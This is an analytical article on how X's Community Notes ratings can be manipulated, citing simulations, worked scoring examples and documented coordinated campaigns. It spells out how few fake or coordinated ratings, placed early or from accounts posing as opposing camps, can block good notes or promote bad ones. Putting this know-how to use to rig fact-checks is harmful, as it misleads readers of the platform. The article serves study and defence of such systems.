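Truong and colleagues saw the filter fail in much the same way. It removed nearly all the bad raters when there were few of them, but stopped working once there were enough to shift the verdicts it used to judge them. For indiscriminate raters, this happened at a share of about 12%, which is also where the error rates reached 100%. Even when the filter caught coordinated bad raters, most of the people it removed were honest.

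When Truong and colleagues ran the simulations with the filter switched off, the error rates hardly changed, so the filter's breakdown can't be the whole explanation. More likely, the filter offered little protection to begin with, and a fifth of a note's raters can hold down its score with or without it. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) traces part of the weakness to the core model, which gives all raters equal influence on a note's estimated quality, and proposes weighting them instead.

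### How closely the simulation resembles X

The simulated raters are in some ways an easy test for the algorithm, because they follow its own formula and disagree along only one dimension. Truong and colleagues argue that the algorithm should at least pass a test built on its own assumptions, and that real prejudices, which have many dimensions, would probably make it perform worse. But the simulation also makes attackers look more effective than they would be, because its bad raters know each note's true helpfulness exactly, whereas real ones would waste votes on notes that were going to fail anyway.

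The study also leaves out much of the live system. Its code repository, osome-iu's *Vulnerabilities of X's Community Notes to rater bias and manipulation*, describes the algorithm studied as the core version. The simulated notes have no text and no detailed tags explaining each rating, so components that depend on either could not run.

Several of X's safeguards can only keep a note hidden, so adding more of them would not necessarily make blocking harder. Selvam and colleagues report that a note needs at least four Helpful ratings from each side of zero. X also recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and a note that then scores too low has to gather more ratings. According to *Community Notes by X*, the scorer also refits the model several times with extra extreme ratings from "pseudo-raters" and uses the lower end of the resulting range to decide whether a note is helpful.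 All three safeguards make it harder to promote a bad note, but none can restore a good note that raters have voted down. X's software for spotting accounts that rate in step is more useful against blocking because it can discard those accounts' ratings.

Truong and colleagues also picked their bad raters at random, so those raters were no more active than anyone else, whereas activity on X is very uneven. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reran X's production code without the most active raters and found that the set of notes given each status changed substantially. If determined partisans also rate more than other people, a much smaller share of accounts could supply 20% of the ratings on the notes they care about.

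Data from X suggest that one-sided objections cause notes to disappear. In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024, and found that 30.2% later disappeared. They used past ratings to sort raters into those who usually agreed with a note's writer, those who usually disagreed, and everyone else. Once a note appeared, raters who usually agreed with its writer became more supportive and those who usually disagreed became more hostile. This split was widest for notes that later disappeared.

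The hostile group supplied only 7.9% of the ratings in the four hours before and after display. When Chuai and colleagues reran the algorithm without that group's later ratings, helpfulness scores rose most for the notes that had disappeared. Removing mostly negative ratings would raise nearly any note's score, so this doesn't prove that the notes deserved to stay. But the hostile raters turned against notes that cited high-quality sources, which suggests that poor sourcing wasn't their main objection. Chuai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish individual bias from coordinated manipulation with their data, though readers of the post lose the note in either case.

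### Five to 20% of whom?

X's dataset from June 2025 has 1,153,498 raters, and 5 to 20% of them would be about 58,000 to 231,000 people, more than almost any campaign could recruit or fake. But the average simulated note had only 92 ratings, and 5 to 20% of those is about 5 to 18. Community Notes can therefore look very hard or very easy to manipulate, depending on whether the percentage is applied to all raters or to the ratings on one note.

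The two figures measure different things. In the simulation, bad raters saw notes at random, and the average rater rated 171 of the 20,000 notes. Bad raters therefore had to make up a fifth of all raters to supply a fifth of the ratings on every targeted note. This makes the large figure a fair guide to what it would take to block one side's notes across the whole platform.

Real contributors choose which notes to rate, so a group that wants to block a particular note can send everyone there. What matters then is the group's share of that note's ratings. If *H* honest people have rated a note, the attackers reach a share *s* of the new total by adding

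s × H / (1 − s)

ratings. To make up a fifth of the total, they need 23 ratings on a note that already has 92 honest ones, 5 on a note that has 20, and 250 on a note that has 1,000. The cheapest time to block a note is early, while few people have rated it.

The small figure is a limited guide to an attack on one note, because it comes from a system in which bad raters had already affected the verdicts on thousands of notes. An attack on one note leaves the other verdicts unchanged. Accounts that did little except vote down good notes would soon fail the helpfulness filter, and the model would also treat them as harsh raters and give their objections less weight. Accounts that rated sensibly elsewhere would avoid both problems. Someone with 30 valid ratings who opposed three good notes and matched the verdict on the other 27 would score 0.90.

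A group making up far less than 5% of the platform can therefore block notes of its choosing. Indicator's *Inside a pro conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes a pro-Conservative network that appears to have done this. Blocking many notes is harder because each one requires a new set of ratings, and accounts that keep voting together become easier to detect.

### A near-veto in Polis

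On Community Notes, honest ratings dilute a hostile bloc's influence. In Polis they may not, because Polis scores a statement by multiplying its estimated approval rates in separate opinion groups. If a consultation has two groups and each approves of a statement at an estimated rate of 0.9, the statement scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

Now 18 people join, all disagree with the statement, and Polis places them in a third group. Because none of the 18 agree, the group's estimated approval is (0 + 1) / (18 + 2) = 0.05, and the statement's score falls to 0.81 × 0.05, or about 0.04. A statement that all 18 support would score 0.77 if the other two groups approved of it at the same rates. The result would be the same whether the original groups had a hundred members each or a hundred thousand.

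The effect depends on whether the newcomers form their own group. If Polis instead put them into an existing group in which 89 of 98 voters agreed, that group's estimate would fall from 0.90 to 0.76 and the statement's score from 0.81 to only 0.69. According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups*, Polis forms groups using k-means, which gathers participants around a chosen number of average positions. It picks the number of groups with the silhouette coefficient, which measures how much closer people are to their own group than to the next nearest one. A bloc has the best chance of becoming a group if its members vote alike on many statements and unlike everyone else, which people working together can easily arrange.

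Members of the minorities that the Computational Democracy Project wants to protect also often vote like one another and differently from everyone else, so the votes alone can't show whether the third group is a community with a shared grievance or one person with 18 accounts.

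## Forging agreement with accounts on both sides

Disagreement from one side can block a good note, but getting a bad note displayed usually takes approval from accounts that the scoring model places in opposing viewpoint groups. Most of the evidence on how hard that approval is to fake comes from Selvam and colleagues.

Baxter, Hilgard, Miller and Coleman work on Community Notes at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and Selvam was once an intern on the same team, which they disclose as a conflict of interest. They have an interest in showing that the system is sound and that the defences they added to it work. Their main finding runs against that interest and is based on code and ratings that X had made public, but their more reassuring remarks about X's other safeguards call for more caution.

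### A viewpoint that an account can act out

The model infers viewpoints only from ratings, so two accounts that rated the same notes identically would get the same viewpoint factor, even if one belonged to a lifelong conservative and the other to someone paid to imitate one. Selvam and colleagues describe this as a fundamental property of the method.

The researchers tested this by adding 100 simulated accounts to the public dataset from January 2025. Their target viewpoint factors were evenly spaced from −0.5 to 0.5, a range that covers most real raters. Each account rated 100 randomly chosen notes roughly as someone with its target viewpoint would, using estimates of how each note would be received. When the researchers reran the matrix factorisation, the accounts received factors ranging from −0.4 to 0.4.

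The accounts fell a little short of the most extreme targets, probably in part because the penalty on factors pulls them towards zero for raters with short histories. A history of 100 ratings is longer than most but not unusual. In the data behind *Two Fault Lines*, about 36% of the raters with enough ratings to be included had made at least 100.

Until such accounts act together, they rate much as sincere partisans would, so their ratings give the model no basis for treating them differently. These early ratings may do no harm.

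### One rating from the other side

In the earlier example, ten Helpful ratings from raters at −0.5 gave a note an intercept of 0.28 and a viewpoint factor of −0.69. Under the same simplified penalties, an eleventh Helpful rating from a rater at −0.5 changes neither number. If the eleventh rating instead comes from a rater at +0.4, at the edge of the range the simulated accounts reached, the intercept rises to 0.46 and the viewpoint factor moves to −0.30. The note then passes both core tests for display.

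One rating matters so much because it comes from the only rater on the right, so it largely determines whether the support looks partisan. With all ten supporters at −0.5, the fitted line slopes down to the right, and its height at +0.4 is almost zero. The model therefore predicts only average leniency from a rater there. A Helpful rating at +0.4 is 0.66 above that prediction, so the line flattens and its height at zero, the note intercept, rises. A Not Helpful rating from the same account would have lowered the intercept to 0.17.

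The live scorer is less sensitive on notes with few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that the scorer's fixed penalty on the intercept has the same effect as giving every note about nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness. With that penalty, the rating from +0.4 raises the intercept only from 0.21 to 0.27.

But the fixed penalty matters less as ratings accumulate. If a note has a hundred Helpful ratings from raters at −0.5, three more from raters at +0.4 raise its intercept from 0.28 to 0.42. The core score would then require fewer ratings from the right than X's separate minimum of four Helpful ratings from each side. This calculation assumes that no real rater on the right objects, which is unlikely for a note that so many people on the left have seen, so real notes give a better idea of the risk.

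### The manipulation resistance score

The manipulation resistance score is the smallest number of added ratings that would push a note over the display threshold. Finding the exact minimum would mean comparing every possible combination of ratings, so Selvam and colleagues approximated it. Their program found the single rating that would raise the intercept most, added it, refitted the note's parameters and repeated these steps until the intercept passed 0.40.

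They applied this to notes less than two weeks old, whose status X had not yet locked, using the live scorer's penalties. In one version, the added raters could have viewpoint factors from −0.4 to 0.4, the range the simulated accounts had reached. In the other, the factors could run from −1 to 1, as real raters' do. The table gives the share of notes that fewer than ten added ratings could push over the threshold.

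| Notes with an intercept below | Added raters between −0.4 and 0.4 | Added raters between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (the threshold for Not Helpful) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.13 (the 25th percentile) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (the median) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (the display threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

Each row includes the notes in the rows above it, so the table understates how steeply the risk rises near the threshold. About 14% to 20% of notes between the 25th percentile and the median were within reach. If about nine in ten notes were below 0.40, slightly more than half of the notes between 0.24 and 0.40 were within reach.

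No note that raters had clearly rejected could be rescued with fewer than ten ratings. Notes with lower intercepts or more ratings generally took more effort, although some heavily rated notes were still vulnerable.

A low intercept can mean that few people have rated a note, though Selvam and colleagues describe the notes below the median as "lower quality". Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that passed every core test except the 0.40 threshold, and found that 33.7% would pass that too with enough further ratings like the ones they already had. Some notes that a few fake ratings could promote may therefore be good notes with too few ratings. The resistance score measures how far a note is from being displayed, not how much harm displaying it would do, and the study did not check how many of the vulnerable notes were false or misleading.

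### Taking displayed notes down

Selvam and colleagues estimated that a handful of ratings could take down many displayed notes. They ran the same procedure in reverse, looking for the ratings that would lower a note's intercept fastest.

Having accounts on both sides can determine whether an attacker succeeds in promoting a one-sided note, but it helps much less in lowering a note's score. The evenly supported note from the earlier example starts at 0.57. Bringing it below 0.40 takes four Not Helpful ratings from accounts at +0.5, or three from a mix of accounts at −0.4 and +0.4.

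On the live system, removing a note could take more or fewer ratings than the calculation suggests. In some cases X takes down a displayed note only after its intercept falls below 0.39, so an attack could need more ratings. But if many raters attach critical tags to a note, such as one for missing or unreliable sources, the note needs an intercept of 0.50 to stay up, so fewer ratings might be enough.

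### When a Not Helpful rating raises the score

In the same calculations, a Not Helpful rating sometimes raises a note's helpfulness score, and by more than a Helpful rating from the same person would. The table starts from the same ten Helpful ratings at −0.5 and uses the simplified penalties.

| Eleventh rating | Note's viewpoint factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.69 | 0.28 |
| Helpful, from −1 | −0.52 | 0.32 |
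| Not Helpful, from −1 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

A rater at −1 is on the same side as the ten supporters but further out. The original line slopes down to the right, so the model predicts that a rater at −1 will like the note even more than the supporters did. A Not Helpful rating from −1 pulls the left end of the line down. The ten supporters' ratings keep the line high at −0.5, so it pivots around that point and rises everywhere to the right. This raises the note intercept, which is the line's height at zero.

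The model's inference is partly reasonable. If left-leaning raters approve of a note and someone much further left rejects it, partisan feeling becomes a worse explanation for the approval. But the model then estimates that the note has support at zero on the left-right scale, where nobody has rated it. Selvam and colleagues call this result arguably undesirable, since rating a note Not Helpful shouldn't make it score as more helpful.

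They also work out when this happens. Suppose *N* existing raters have an average viewpoint factor of *m*, and the new rater's is *x*. A Not Helpful rating does more for the note than a Helpful one when

variance of the existing raters' factors < *m* × (*x* − *m*) − 0.03 × (1 + 1/*N*)

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.25 − 0.033, or about 0.22. The ten supporters all have the same viewpoint, so their variance is zero and the condition holds. It fails if existing raters are spread widely across the line, or if the new rater is closer to the middle than they are.

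Selvam and colleagues say in their lay summary that the paradox occurs "in unusual cases", and the formula supports this. The simulated accounts all stayed within 0.4 of the middle. For a rater at −0.4, the right-hand side of the formula is at most 0.01, so the paradox would occur only if the existing raters were all close to −0.2. It therefore mostly requires a rater more extreme than any of the simulated accounts.

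The size of the effect also depends on the number of ratings. With the live scorer's penalties and only ten supporters, the difference is negligible, with an intercept of 0.22 after a Not Helpful rating from −1 and 0.21 after a Helpful one. With 60 supporters at −0.5, the intercepts are 0.34 and 0.29. Even if the intercept passed 0.40, X would keep a note like this hidden because it requires Helpful ratings from both sides.

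### When a Helpful rating lowers it

The reverse can also happen. Suppose a note has five Helpful ratings from −0.5, and three Helpful and two Not Helpful ratings from +0.5. Under the simplified penalties it scores exactly 0.40. One more Helpful rating, from −1, lowers its score to 0.39.

Laprevotte's explanation is that the model subtracts the effects of the rater's leniency and the viewpoint they share with the note from each rating. If less than 0.40 remains, the rating lowers the score of a note at the threshold. In this example, an enthusiastic rating from a strong partisan on the note's own side leaves only about 0.33. Unlike the earlier paradox, this one can affect ordinary notes with support from both sides.

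Laprevotte proposes a different rule for choosing which notes to publish. It uses eight measures of each note, including the number of raters on each side and the weight of their support and opposition. A note qualifies if it is at least as strong on all eight as several notes that X has already published, and if it passes some further checks. With raters' positions held fixed, an extra supporting rating can never disqualify a note. In a replay of 857,256 notes created between November 2025 and August 2026, the rule would have published 75.4% of the notes that X had published, along with 35,945 others.

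The guarantee doesn't cover Not Helpful ratings. These add to the number of raters on a side, which is one of the eight measures, so in principle they could still help a note qualify. The rule fixes an oddity in the scoring but wouldn't stop synthetic consensus, because it relies on X's model to assign each rater a side and would count a convincing fake account as real support from the side it imitates.

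### Why the real number could be higher or lower

The resistance scores cover only the core matrix factorisation, and X runs many other checks before it displays a note. Some look for accounts that repeatedly rate together, and another holds back newly successful notes to gather more ratings. X has also added a filter, developed as part of the study, that compares a note's overall score with its score among contributors whom X asked to rate it. Any of these checks could stop an attack or raise the number of ratings it needs above ten. The requirement for support from both sides would add only a few ratings to an attack, because accounts built to fake consensus already meet it.

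The calculation also assumes that nobody else rates the note during the attack. In practice, a displayed note attracts attention, and honest ratings can quickly undo forged ones. In the example where a single rating from +0.4 raised the score to 0.46, one Not Helpful rating from a real person at +0.5 brings it back down to 0.33, so the attacker would have to keep adding ratings. Even so, a bad note displayed for a few hours could mislead many people, because posts get much of their attention early. Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026), in *Community Notes Across Platforms*, cite a median delay of 18.1 hours before a note appears, while a typical post gets half of its reposts within 6.25 hours. An attacker who got a note displayed sooner would reach more readers than most honest notes do.

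Errors in positioning the accounts matter less. When Selvam and colleagues let each added rater's viewpoint factor differ from its target by up to 0.15, the attack needed at most one extra rating in 99% of cases.

Other simplifications make the scores too high. The program picks the best rating at each step, so it may miss a combination that needs fewer ratings. It also assumes every added rater is average in leniency, although approval from a habitually harsh rater would count for more. The data are from January 2025, so the study doesn't cover a second model that X has used since late 2025, which can publish notes with fewer ratings, according to Laprevotte.

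Fewer than ten ratings is a reasonable estimate of what it takes to move the core score of a vulnerable note. Getting such a note displayed on X and keeping it there probably takes more, at least for anyone who tries it repeatedly, but we can't calculate a corrected figure from these considerations, and no public experiment has measured one.

### Would more viewpoint dimensions help?

If one line of disagreement is too easy to fake, X could model several, and an account would then have to fake a position on each. According to X's documentation, quoted in *Two Fault Lines*, the model uses a single factor "to avoid overfitting", and X expects to add more as its data grow.

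Suppose the model had one viewpoint factor for politics and another for trust in institutions. Ten Helpful ratings from people at −0.5 on both would give a note an intercept of 0.18 under the simplified penalties, compared with 0.28 in the one-factor model, because viewpoint can now explain the support in two ways. The effect of an eleventh Helpful rating depends on who gives it:

| Eleventh Helpful rating from | Note intercept |
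|---|---|
| +0.4 on politics, −0.5 on trust | 0.25 |
| +0.4 on politics, +0.4 on trust | 0.45 |

With the second factor, an account would have to fake both differences, not only the political one. That is harder, but an account that managed it would work about as well as before, because the model still estimates each position from past ratings.

Selvam and colleagues' concern about tone and humour is that extra dimensions may not match real ideological divisions. Newer evidence suggests that at least one more division is real. In *Two Fault Lines*, a second dimension, interpreted as trust in institutions, reduced the error in predicting held-back ratings by 6%, while a third reduced it by only 0.3%. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, compared X's existing factor with independent ideology scales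 in 13 countries. The factor matched the left–right scale and, in part, a scale of hostility to elites, which would make sense if X is combining two kinds of disagreement into one number.

To address part of the objection, *Two Fault Lines* also estimated raters' positions without using any notes about COVID or Ukraine, then used those positions to predict ratings of notes on those subjects. The second dimension improved the predictions more than the first did. It therefore reflects something lasting about raters and not just the topic of a note, though some of it could still be leniency.

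Requiring agreement across both dimensions could also hide more good notes, because it would be stricter than the current rule, and X already displays fewer than one note in ten. Requiring agreement across either dimension would let more notes through, but an attacker could then choose whichever division was easier to fake. There is a fairly strong case that a second dimension would describe disagreement better, but as a defence it would make agreement only somewhat harder to forge, and it would hide some notes that readers might have found useful.

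### Would less open data help?

Since anyone can rerun X's scoring, attackers can check where their accounts fall on the viewpoint line and look for notes close to the threshold. Selvam and colleagues say this analysis requires almost no resources, and that X could not make it much more demanding without becoming less open.

Withholding the data would make attacks less precise, but it would not change how the model infers viewpoints. People who follow politics closely already have a good idea of what each camp likes, so they could still build accounts on both sides by rating as each camp would. Without the data, they would have more trouble confirming that this had worked.

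The best argument for openness is that outsiders can look for weaknesses too. X says it publishes the algorithm and data so that anyone can audit them, which is how the Stanford researchers could do this study with X's staff. X deployed defences before the paper appeared and released the code for them. Truong and colleagues also used X's open code to simulate blocking.

According to Meta's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), a submission to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, Meta started with X's algorithm but now calculates a "Helpful Consensus" score from separate measures of helpfulness and consensus. The resistance scores for X may not apply to that design, and outsiders can't calculate new ones without Meta's code and ratings. Keeping the system closed has not settled doubts about its safety. Laprevotte cites a conclusion that it was too slow and too vulnerable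 to manipulation to extend to more countries.

The number of usable ratings in X's public data fell from 212.9 million on 14 June 2026 to 55.7 million on 5 July, according to *Two Fault Lines*. X keeps only the latest version online, so researchers who did not save the June files can no longer repeat the full analysis. Attackers with saved copies can still use them to study how each camp rates.

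## Coordinated rating on live platforms and how it is detected

Journalists can look for past manipulation using the same public ratings that help attackers. Two investigations have documented organised attempts to remove notes from posts on X, and in both cases the notes had appeared and later disappeared. Neither found accounts posing as opposing camps to get a bad note displayed, the attack that Selvam and colleagues simulated. That attack may be rarer, but it would also be harder to find, because successfully forged agreement looks like the real agreement that X wants to reward.

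### Five accounts in the 2024 British election

During the 2024 UK general election, five accounts tried to remove notes from posts by then prime minister Rishi Sunak and other Conservative accounts. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, analysed 84 of these posts and found that the five accounts had voted down 97% of the corrective notes on them. They also regularly wrote "No Note Needed" notes, which tell other contributors that a post isn't misleading. Two of the accounts were active almost exclusively during the election.

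The evidence that the accounts worked together is fairly good, because they sometimes wrote notes with exactly the same text. Five Conservatives who had never met would be unlikely to do that, though they might all vote down nearly every correction of Sunak. The evidence doesn't show who ran the accounts, which could have belonged to five volunteers, to party workers or to one person. The Conservative and Labour press offices and X did not answer Indicator's questions.

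The network's effect is also uncertain. Indicator found an unusually large loss of displayed notes on the 84 posts, although some of the targeted notes survived and some of the network's objections were correct. But displayed notes often disappear anyway (30.2% did in the study by Chuai and colleagues). Notes disappear more often from political posts and from posts by authors who are verified or have many followers, so a prime minister's posts during an election would probably lose more notes than average even without an organised effort. Notes on right-leaning authors' posts disappeared somewhat less often, which makes the expected loss harder to estimate.

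How much five ratings matter could depend on when they arrive. In the data that Chuai and colleagues used, a displayed note received an average of 183 ratings, but only about 32 in the four hours before and after it first appeared. Five ratings are less than 3% of 183 but about 16% of 32, which is within the 5–20% range where bad raters suppressed targeted notes in simulations by Truong and colleagues. Posts by a prime minister probably attract more raters than most, which would reduce the network's share.

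Rerunning X's scoring code without the five accounts' ratings would be a more direct test than comparing rates of disappearance. If a note stayed above the threshold without those ratings, the ratings were probably decisive. The test would still miss some of the network's influence, because its "No Note Needed" notes may have persuaded other contributors to object.

### An appeal to 160,000 subscribers

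In the second case, the organiser asked for votes openly. In March 2025, an account called Shadow of Ezra claimed on X that Jacqueline Kennedy had used "vitamin B" as a code for methamphetamine in a phone call with Lyndon Johnson. A note disputing this reached Helpful status about three hours after the post. Shadow of Ezra then asked the more than 160,000 subscribers of its Telegram channel to rate the note as not helpful. After about 24 hours, the note went back to "Needs More Ratings".

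The Tow Center for Digital Journalism reported the case in CJR's *Get Noted* (2025). It found at least twenty other appeals by Shadow of Ezra and another channel, The General, against notes on their own posts.

The appeal proves that its author intended to coordinate ratings, whereas Indicator had to infer intent from behaviour. But CJR does not report how many subscribers rated the note, or what happened to the other notes. Most subscribers probably weren't Community Notes contributors and couldn't rate anything. Still, if only one in a thousand rated the note, that would add 160 ratings, five times as many as a displayed note typically has around when it first appears. The appeal could plausibly have brought the note down, but about three in ten displayed notes disappear anyway.

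### Musk's accusation

On 20 February 2025, Elon Musk, who owns X, wrote that Community Notes was "increasingly being gamed by governments & legacy media" and that he was working on a fix. He gave no evidence, according to *Elon Musk says he’s going to ‘fix’ Community Notes on X* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

According to the Washington Examiner's *Musk accuses governments of manipulating X Community Notes* (2025), Musk was responding to a dispute over a note that put the Ukrainian president's approval rating at 57%. The post he quoted objected that the pollster cited in the note was too close to the Ukrainian government and received American funding. Even if true, this would not show that anyone had coordinated ratings of the note. CJR adds that notes had recently corrected some of Musk's own posts, including one repeating a claim that the president's approval rating was 4%.

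As X's owner, Musk could have had staff examine account records that outsiders can't see, so he may have known more than he disclosed. But without evidence, the accusation remains unproven. X's engineers, writing with Selvam, are more cautious and say only that the system has been open to "motivated and well-resourced adversaries" since 2022. They don't describe a particular attack.

### Why a missing note proves little

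Most proposed notes never appear, and many false posts go uncorrected even when nobody is coordinating to block notes. A false post with no note under it is therefore weak evidence of manipulation, though people who suspect manipulation often point to one.

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sites, looked for notes on X posts that made false claims about the elections. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that 93.1% of the claims went unflagged and only 13 posts had notes. The uncorrected posts included at least four false claims that Musk had promoted. These numbers don't show why Community Notes failed to correct the claims.

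NewsGuard's count, used as a base rate, makes a missing note very weak evidence of manipulation. If 93.1% of such posts would have no note even without an organised campaign, and a campaign always succeeded in blocking one, seeing no note would multiply the odds of a campaign by only 1/0.931, or about 1.07. The disappearance of a displayed note is better evidence. If 30.2% of displayed notes would disappear without a campaign, a disappearance would multiply the odds by 1/0.302, or about 3.3, under the same assumption. Both figures are upper limits because real campaigns sometimes fail.

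Ordinary disagreement can block even a simple correction. In June 2026, a rumour spread that Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of the 24,000 votes in a ballot update. The Associated Press's feed had shown other candidates' votes 60 seconds before it showed Pratt's, and someone took a screenshot in between. DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim and together had about 25 million views. Fifty-one of the notes correctly rejected the claim, but none of the 60 reached Helpful status.

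The notes had plenty of ratings, so they didn't fail for lack of attention. DiResta attributes the failure to partisan disagreement. Coordinated raters could have produced the same result, but so could thousands of people who separately believed the election was rigged.

Notes can also arrive too late to matter. *The Trust-Consensus Paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025), from the extremism and disinformation research organisation ISD, examined widely shared false claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton. Only 10% of the sampled claims received a visible note, after an average of 46 hours. The researchers also found that about half of displayed notes were on lighter subjects such as culture and lifestyle, while accurate notes about political events often stayed hidden.

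### X's safeguards against coordination

X has added several checks to the core scoring model. Most make it harder to raise a bad note, and some make it easier to block a good one.

| Safeguard | What it does | Raising a bad note | Blocking a good note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated rater detection | Discards or discounts ratings from accounts that rate in step | Harder | Harder if X discards the objections |
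| Rescoring without the most active 0.1% of raters | Makes a note gather more ratings if its new score is too low | Harder with heavily reused accounts | No harder |
| Minimum Helpful ratings from both sides | Requires at least four from each side | Harder with accounts on one side | No harder |
| Stabilisation period | Delays display by 30 to 180 minutes | Harder with a quick burst of ratings | Little change |
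| Margin of 0.01 | Keeps some displayed notes up until they fall below 0.39 | No harder | Slightly harder |
| Higher bar after critical tags | Raises the required score or blocks the note | Harder | Easier |

None of these checks specifically targets people who want to degrade the whole system, though detecting coordinated accounts would hinder them if they relied on mass blocking. Extra delays and hidden notes also make Community Notes less useful, so an overly cautious system could cause some of the damage these attackers want.

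**Correlated rater detection** targets coordination most directly. X looks for unusual patterns in which accounts rate the same notes. It can then drop the suspicious ratings, or recalculate scores without them to find notes whose intercepts change a lot. Selvam and colleagues expect a group to become easier to detect each time it reuses the same accounts, because the overlap between their ratings grows. A group that acts only once is much harder to detect this way.

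BetaNews' *X uses ‘robustness update’ to improve its flawed Community Notes system* (2025) reports that X extended this check in May 2025 to include signs of coordination between a note's writer and its raters. This could help identify people who write notes and then get associates to approve them.

It is less clear whether the extension helps against blocking. X says in its announcement, which Social Media Today reproduces, that the software "automatically prevents those ratings from contributing to notes achieving helpful status". Read literally, this covers only ratings that help a note get displayed. Social Media Today interprets it more broadly, saying that X will treat coordinated ratings for or against a note as if they came from one user.

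How X treats coordinated ratings can determine whether a note is displayed. In the earlier example, four Not Helpful ratings from raters at +0.5 lowered an evenly supported note from 0.57 to 0.37. If X discarded all four, the score would return to 0.57. If X counted them as one rating, the score would be 0.50 under the same simplified penalties. Either way, the note would be displayed. If X only stopped coordinated Helpful ratings from counting, the score would stay at 0.37 and the note would remain hidden.

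Both documented campaigns took place before the extension, so they don't show how well X's current software would handle them.

**Rescoring without the most active raters** targets accounts that take part in many attacks. The most active 0.1% of about 1.15 million raters is about 1,150 accounts. An attacker could avoid this group by spreading ratings over more accounts, but would have to pay to maintain them. The check can delay a good note that depends on dedicated volunteers, because it also excludes the most active honest raters.

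**Requiring a minimum number of ratings from both sides** stops a note whose high score comes from raters in only one camp. It offers little protection against synthetic consensus, which already uses accounts from both sides.

**The stabilisation period** gives other contributors time to preview and rate a note before the public sees it. Since March 2025, X has held every qualifying note for at least 30 minutes. X can extend the wait to 180 minutes if a statistical model predicts that the note will lose Helpful status. The model uses how raters on each side have voted, which tags they used and, according to a later update to X's documentation, whether the ratings came in bursts.

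The delay makes a quick attack less likely to succeed, but only if enough honest raters respond during the wait. The model can't reject a note, and X displays it afterwards if its score is still high enough. The delay also affects good notes, because X lets the model delay up to 60% of those that eventually keep Helpful status, up from 25% before the change. Three hours is a substantial delay because a typical post gets half its reposts in just over six hours.

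The model also uses ratings of other notes on the same post. A campaign of "No Note Needed" notes, like the one in the British election, could therefore lower the model's confidence in a good correction, but it could not delay the correction by more than the maximum.

The 0.01 margin mainly prevents notes from repeatedly appearing and disappearing as their scores fluctuate around 0.40. It also makes any displayed note, including a bad one, slightly harder to remove. Under the simplified penalties, an evenly supported note needs 80% Helpful ratings to score 0.40 and about 79% to score 0.39. The margin adds only one or two to the number of Not Helpful ratings needed to remove a note with 92 ratings, and about 15 for a note with 1,000.

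**The higher bar after critical tags** uses the reasons raters give for their ratings. X (2025) pays extra attention to the tag "Incorrect" when it is "surprisingly popular" among raters whom the model would not expect to use it, given their viewpoints and the note's. If left-leaning raters apply this tag to a left-leaning note, partisanship is a poor explanation. Depending on the signal's strength, X raises the score the note needs or blocks the note entirely.

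Raising the required score when raters add critical tags is useful against a false note with forged approval, because a few informed critics can have more influence than their ratings alone would give them. Dishonest critics can gain the same influence. When the tags raise the required score from 0.40 to 0.50, an evenly supported note needs about 91.5% Helpful ratings instead of 80%, so the share of objectors needed to keep it hidden falls from about a fifth to about a twelfth.

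X also added a rule in February 2025 that marks a note Not Helpful when at least three raters from each side have rated it and average approval is no more than 40% on both sides. The rule keeps contributors from wasting time on poor notes, but a small group that already had accounts on both sides could trigger it against a good note with few other ratings.

### When innocent people look coordinated

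Detection software can miss coordinated raters or wrongly flag independent ones. Even a small rate of false alarms can affect many people, because independent raters greatly outnumber coordinated ones.

A hypothetical platform has 400,000 raters, roughly as many as Chuai and colleagues had after leaving out those with fewer than five ratings. In this example, 1% of the raters are coordinated, and the software catches 95% of them but also flags 1% of everyone else.

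| | Raters | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated | 4,000 | 3,800 |
| Not coordinated | 396,000 | 3,960 |
| Total | 400,000 | 7,760 |

If 1% of raters are coordinated, and the software correctly classifies 99% of honest raters and 95% of coordinated ones, about 51% of the raters it flags are honest. If only 0.1% of raters were coordinated, about 91% of those flagged would be honest. With 1% coordinated, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1% to keep the honest share of flagged raters down to 10%.

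These numbers are invented, and X's announcement of the extension gave no error rates. In this example, suspending every flagged account would punish about as many innocent people as guilty ones. Ignoring those accounts' ratings on a suspicious note would do much less harm and would affect only 1% of honest raters.

The innocent people are unlikely to be a random 1%, though. People with similar politics follow many of the same accounts, see the same posts at about the same time and tend to rate the notes on them the same way. X also sends contributors to particular notes through notifications and a "Needs Your Help" feed, so its own design causes some of the overlap between raters.

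Chuai and colleagues identified about 78 million pairs of raters who had rated at least five of the same notes. If chance made one in 10,000 of these pairs look suspicious, detection software would flag about 7,800 pairs.

The problem is likely to be worse in small language communities, where a few people rate most of the notes and so often rate the same ones. If half of the 3,960 false alarms in the example were in a community of 20,000 raters, about one in ten raters there would lose influence, and it is already hard for the community's notes to get enough ratings.

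Combining several signs of coordination can reduce these errors. Indicator's case is persuasive because the accounts shared text, targets and voting habits, and two of them were active almost exclusively during the election. Ordinary partisans would often share targets and voting habits, but rarely the exact wording of their notes. Requiring several signs also makes it easier for careful groups to avoid detection, since they can write their own text and vary when they rate. Networks of AI-run accounts could make this variation easier.

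### What outsiders can check on other platforms

Outsiders can find suspicious patterns in X's public data by repeating an analysis like Indicator's, but they usually can't identify a sponsor. They can't see the phone numbers, internet addresses or payments that might reveal whether one person controls several accounts or who is behind them.

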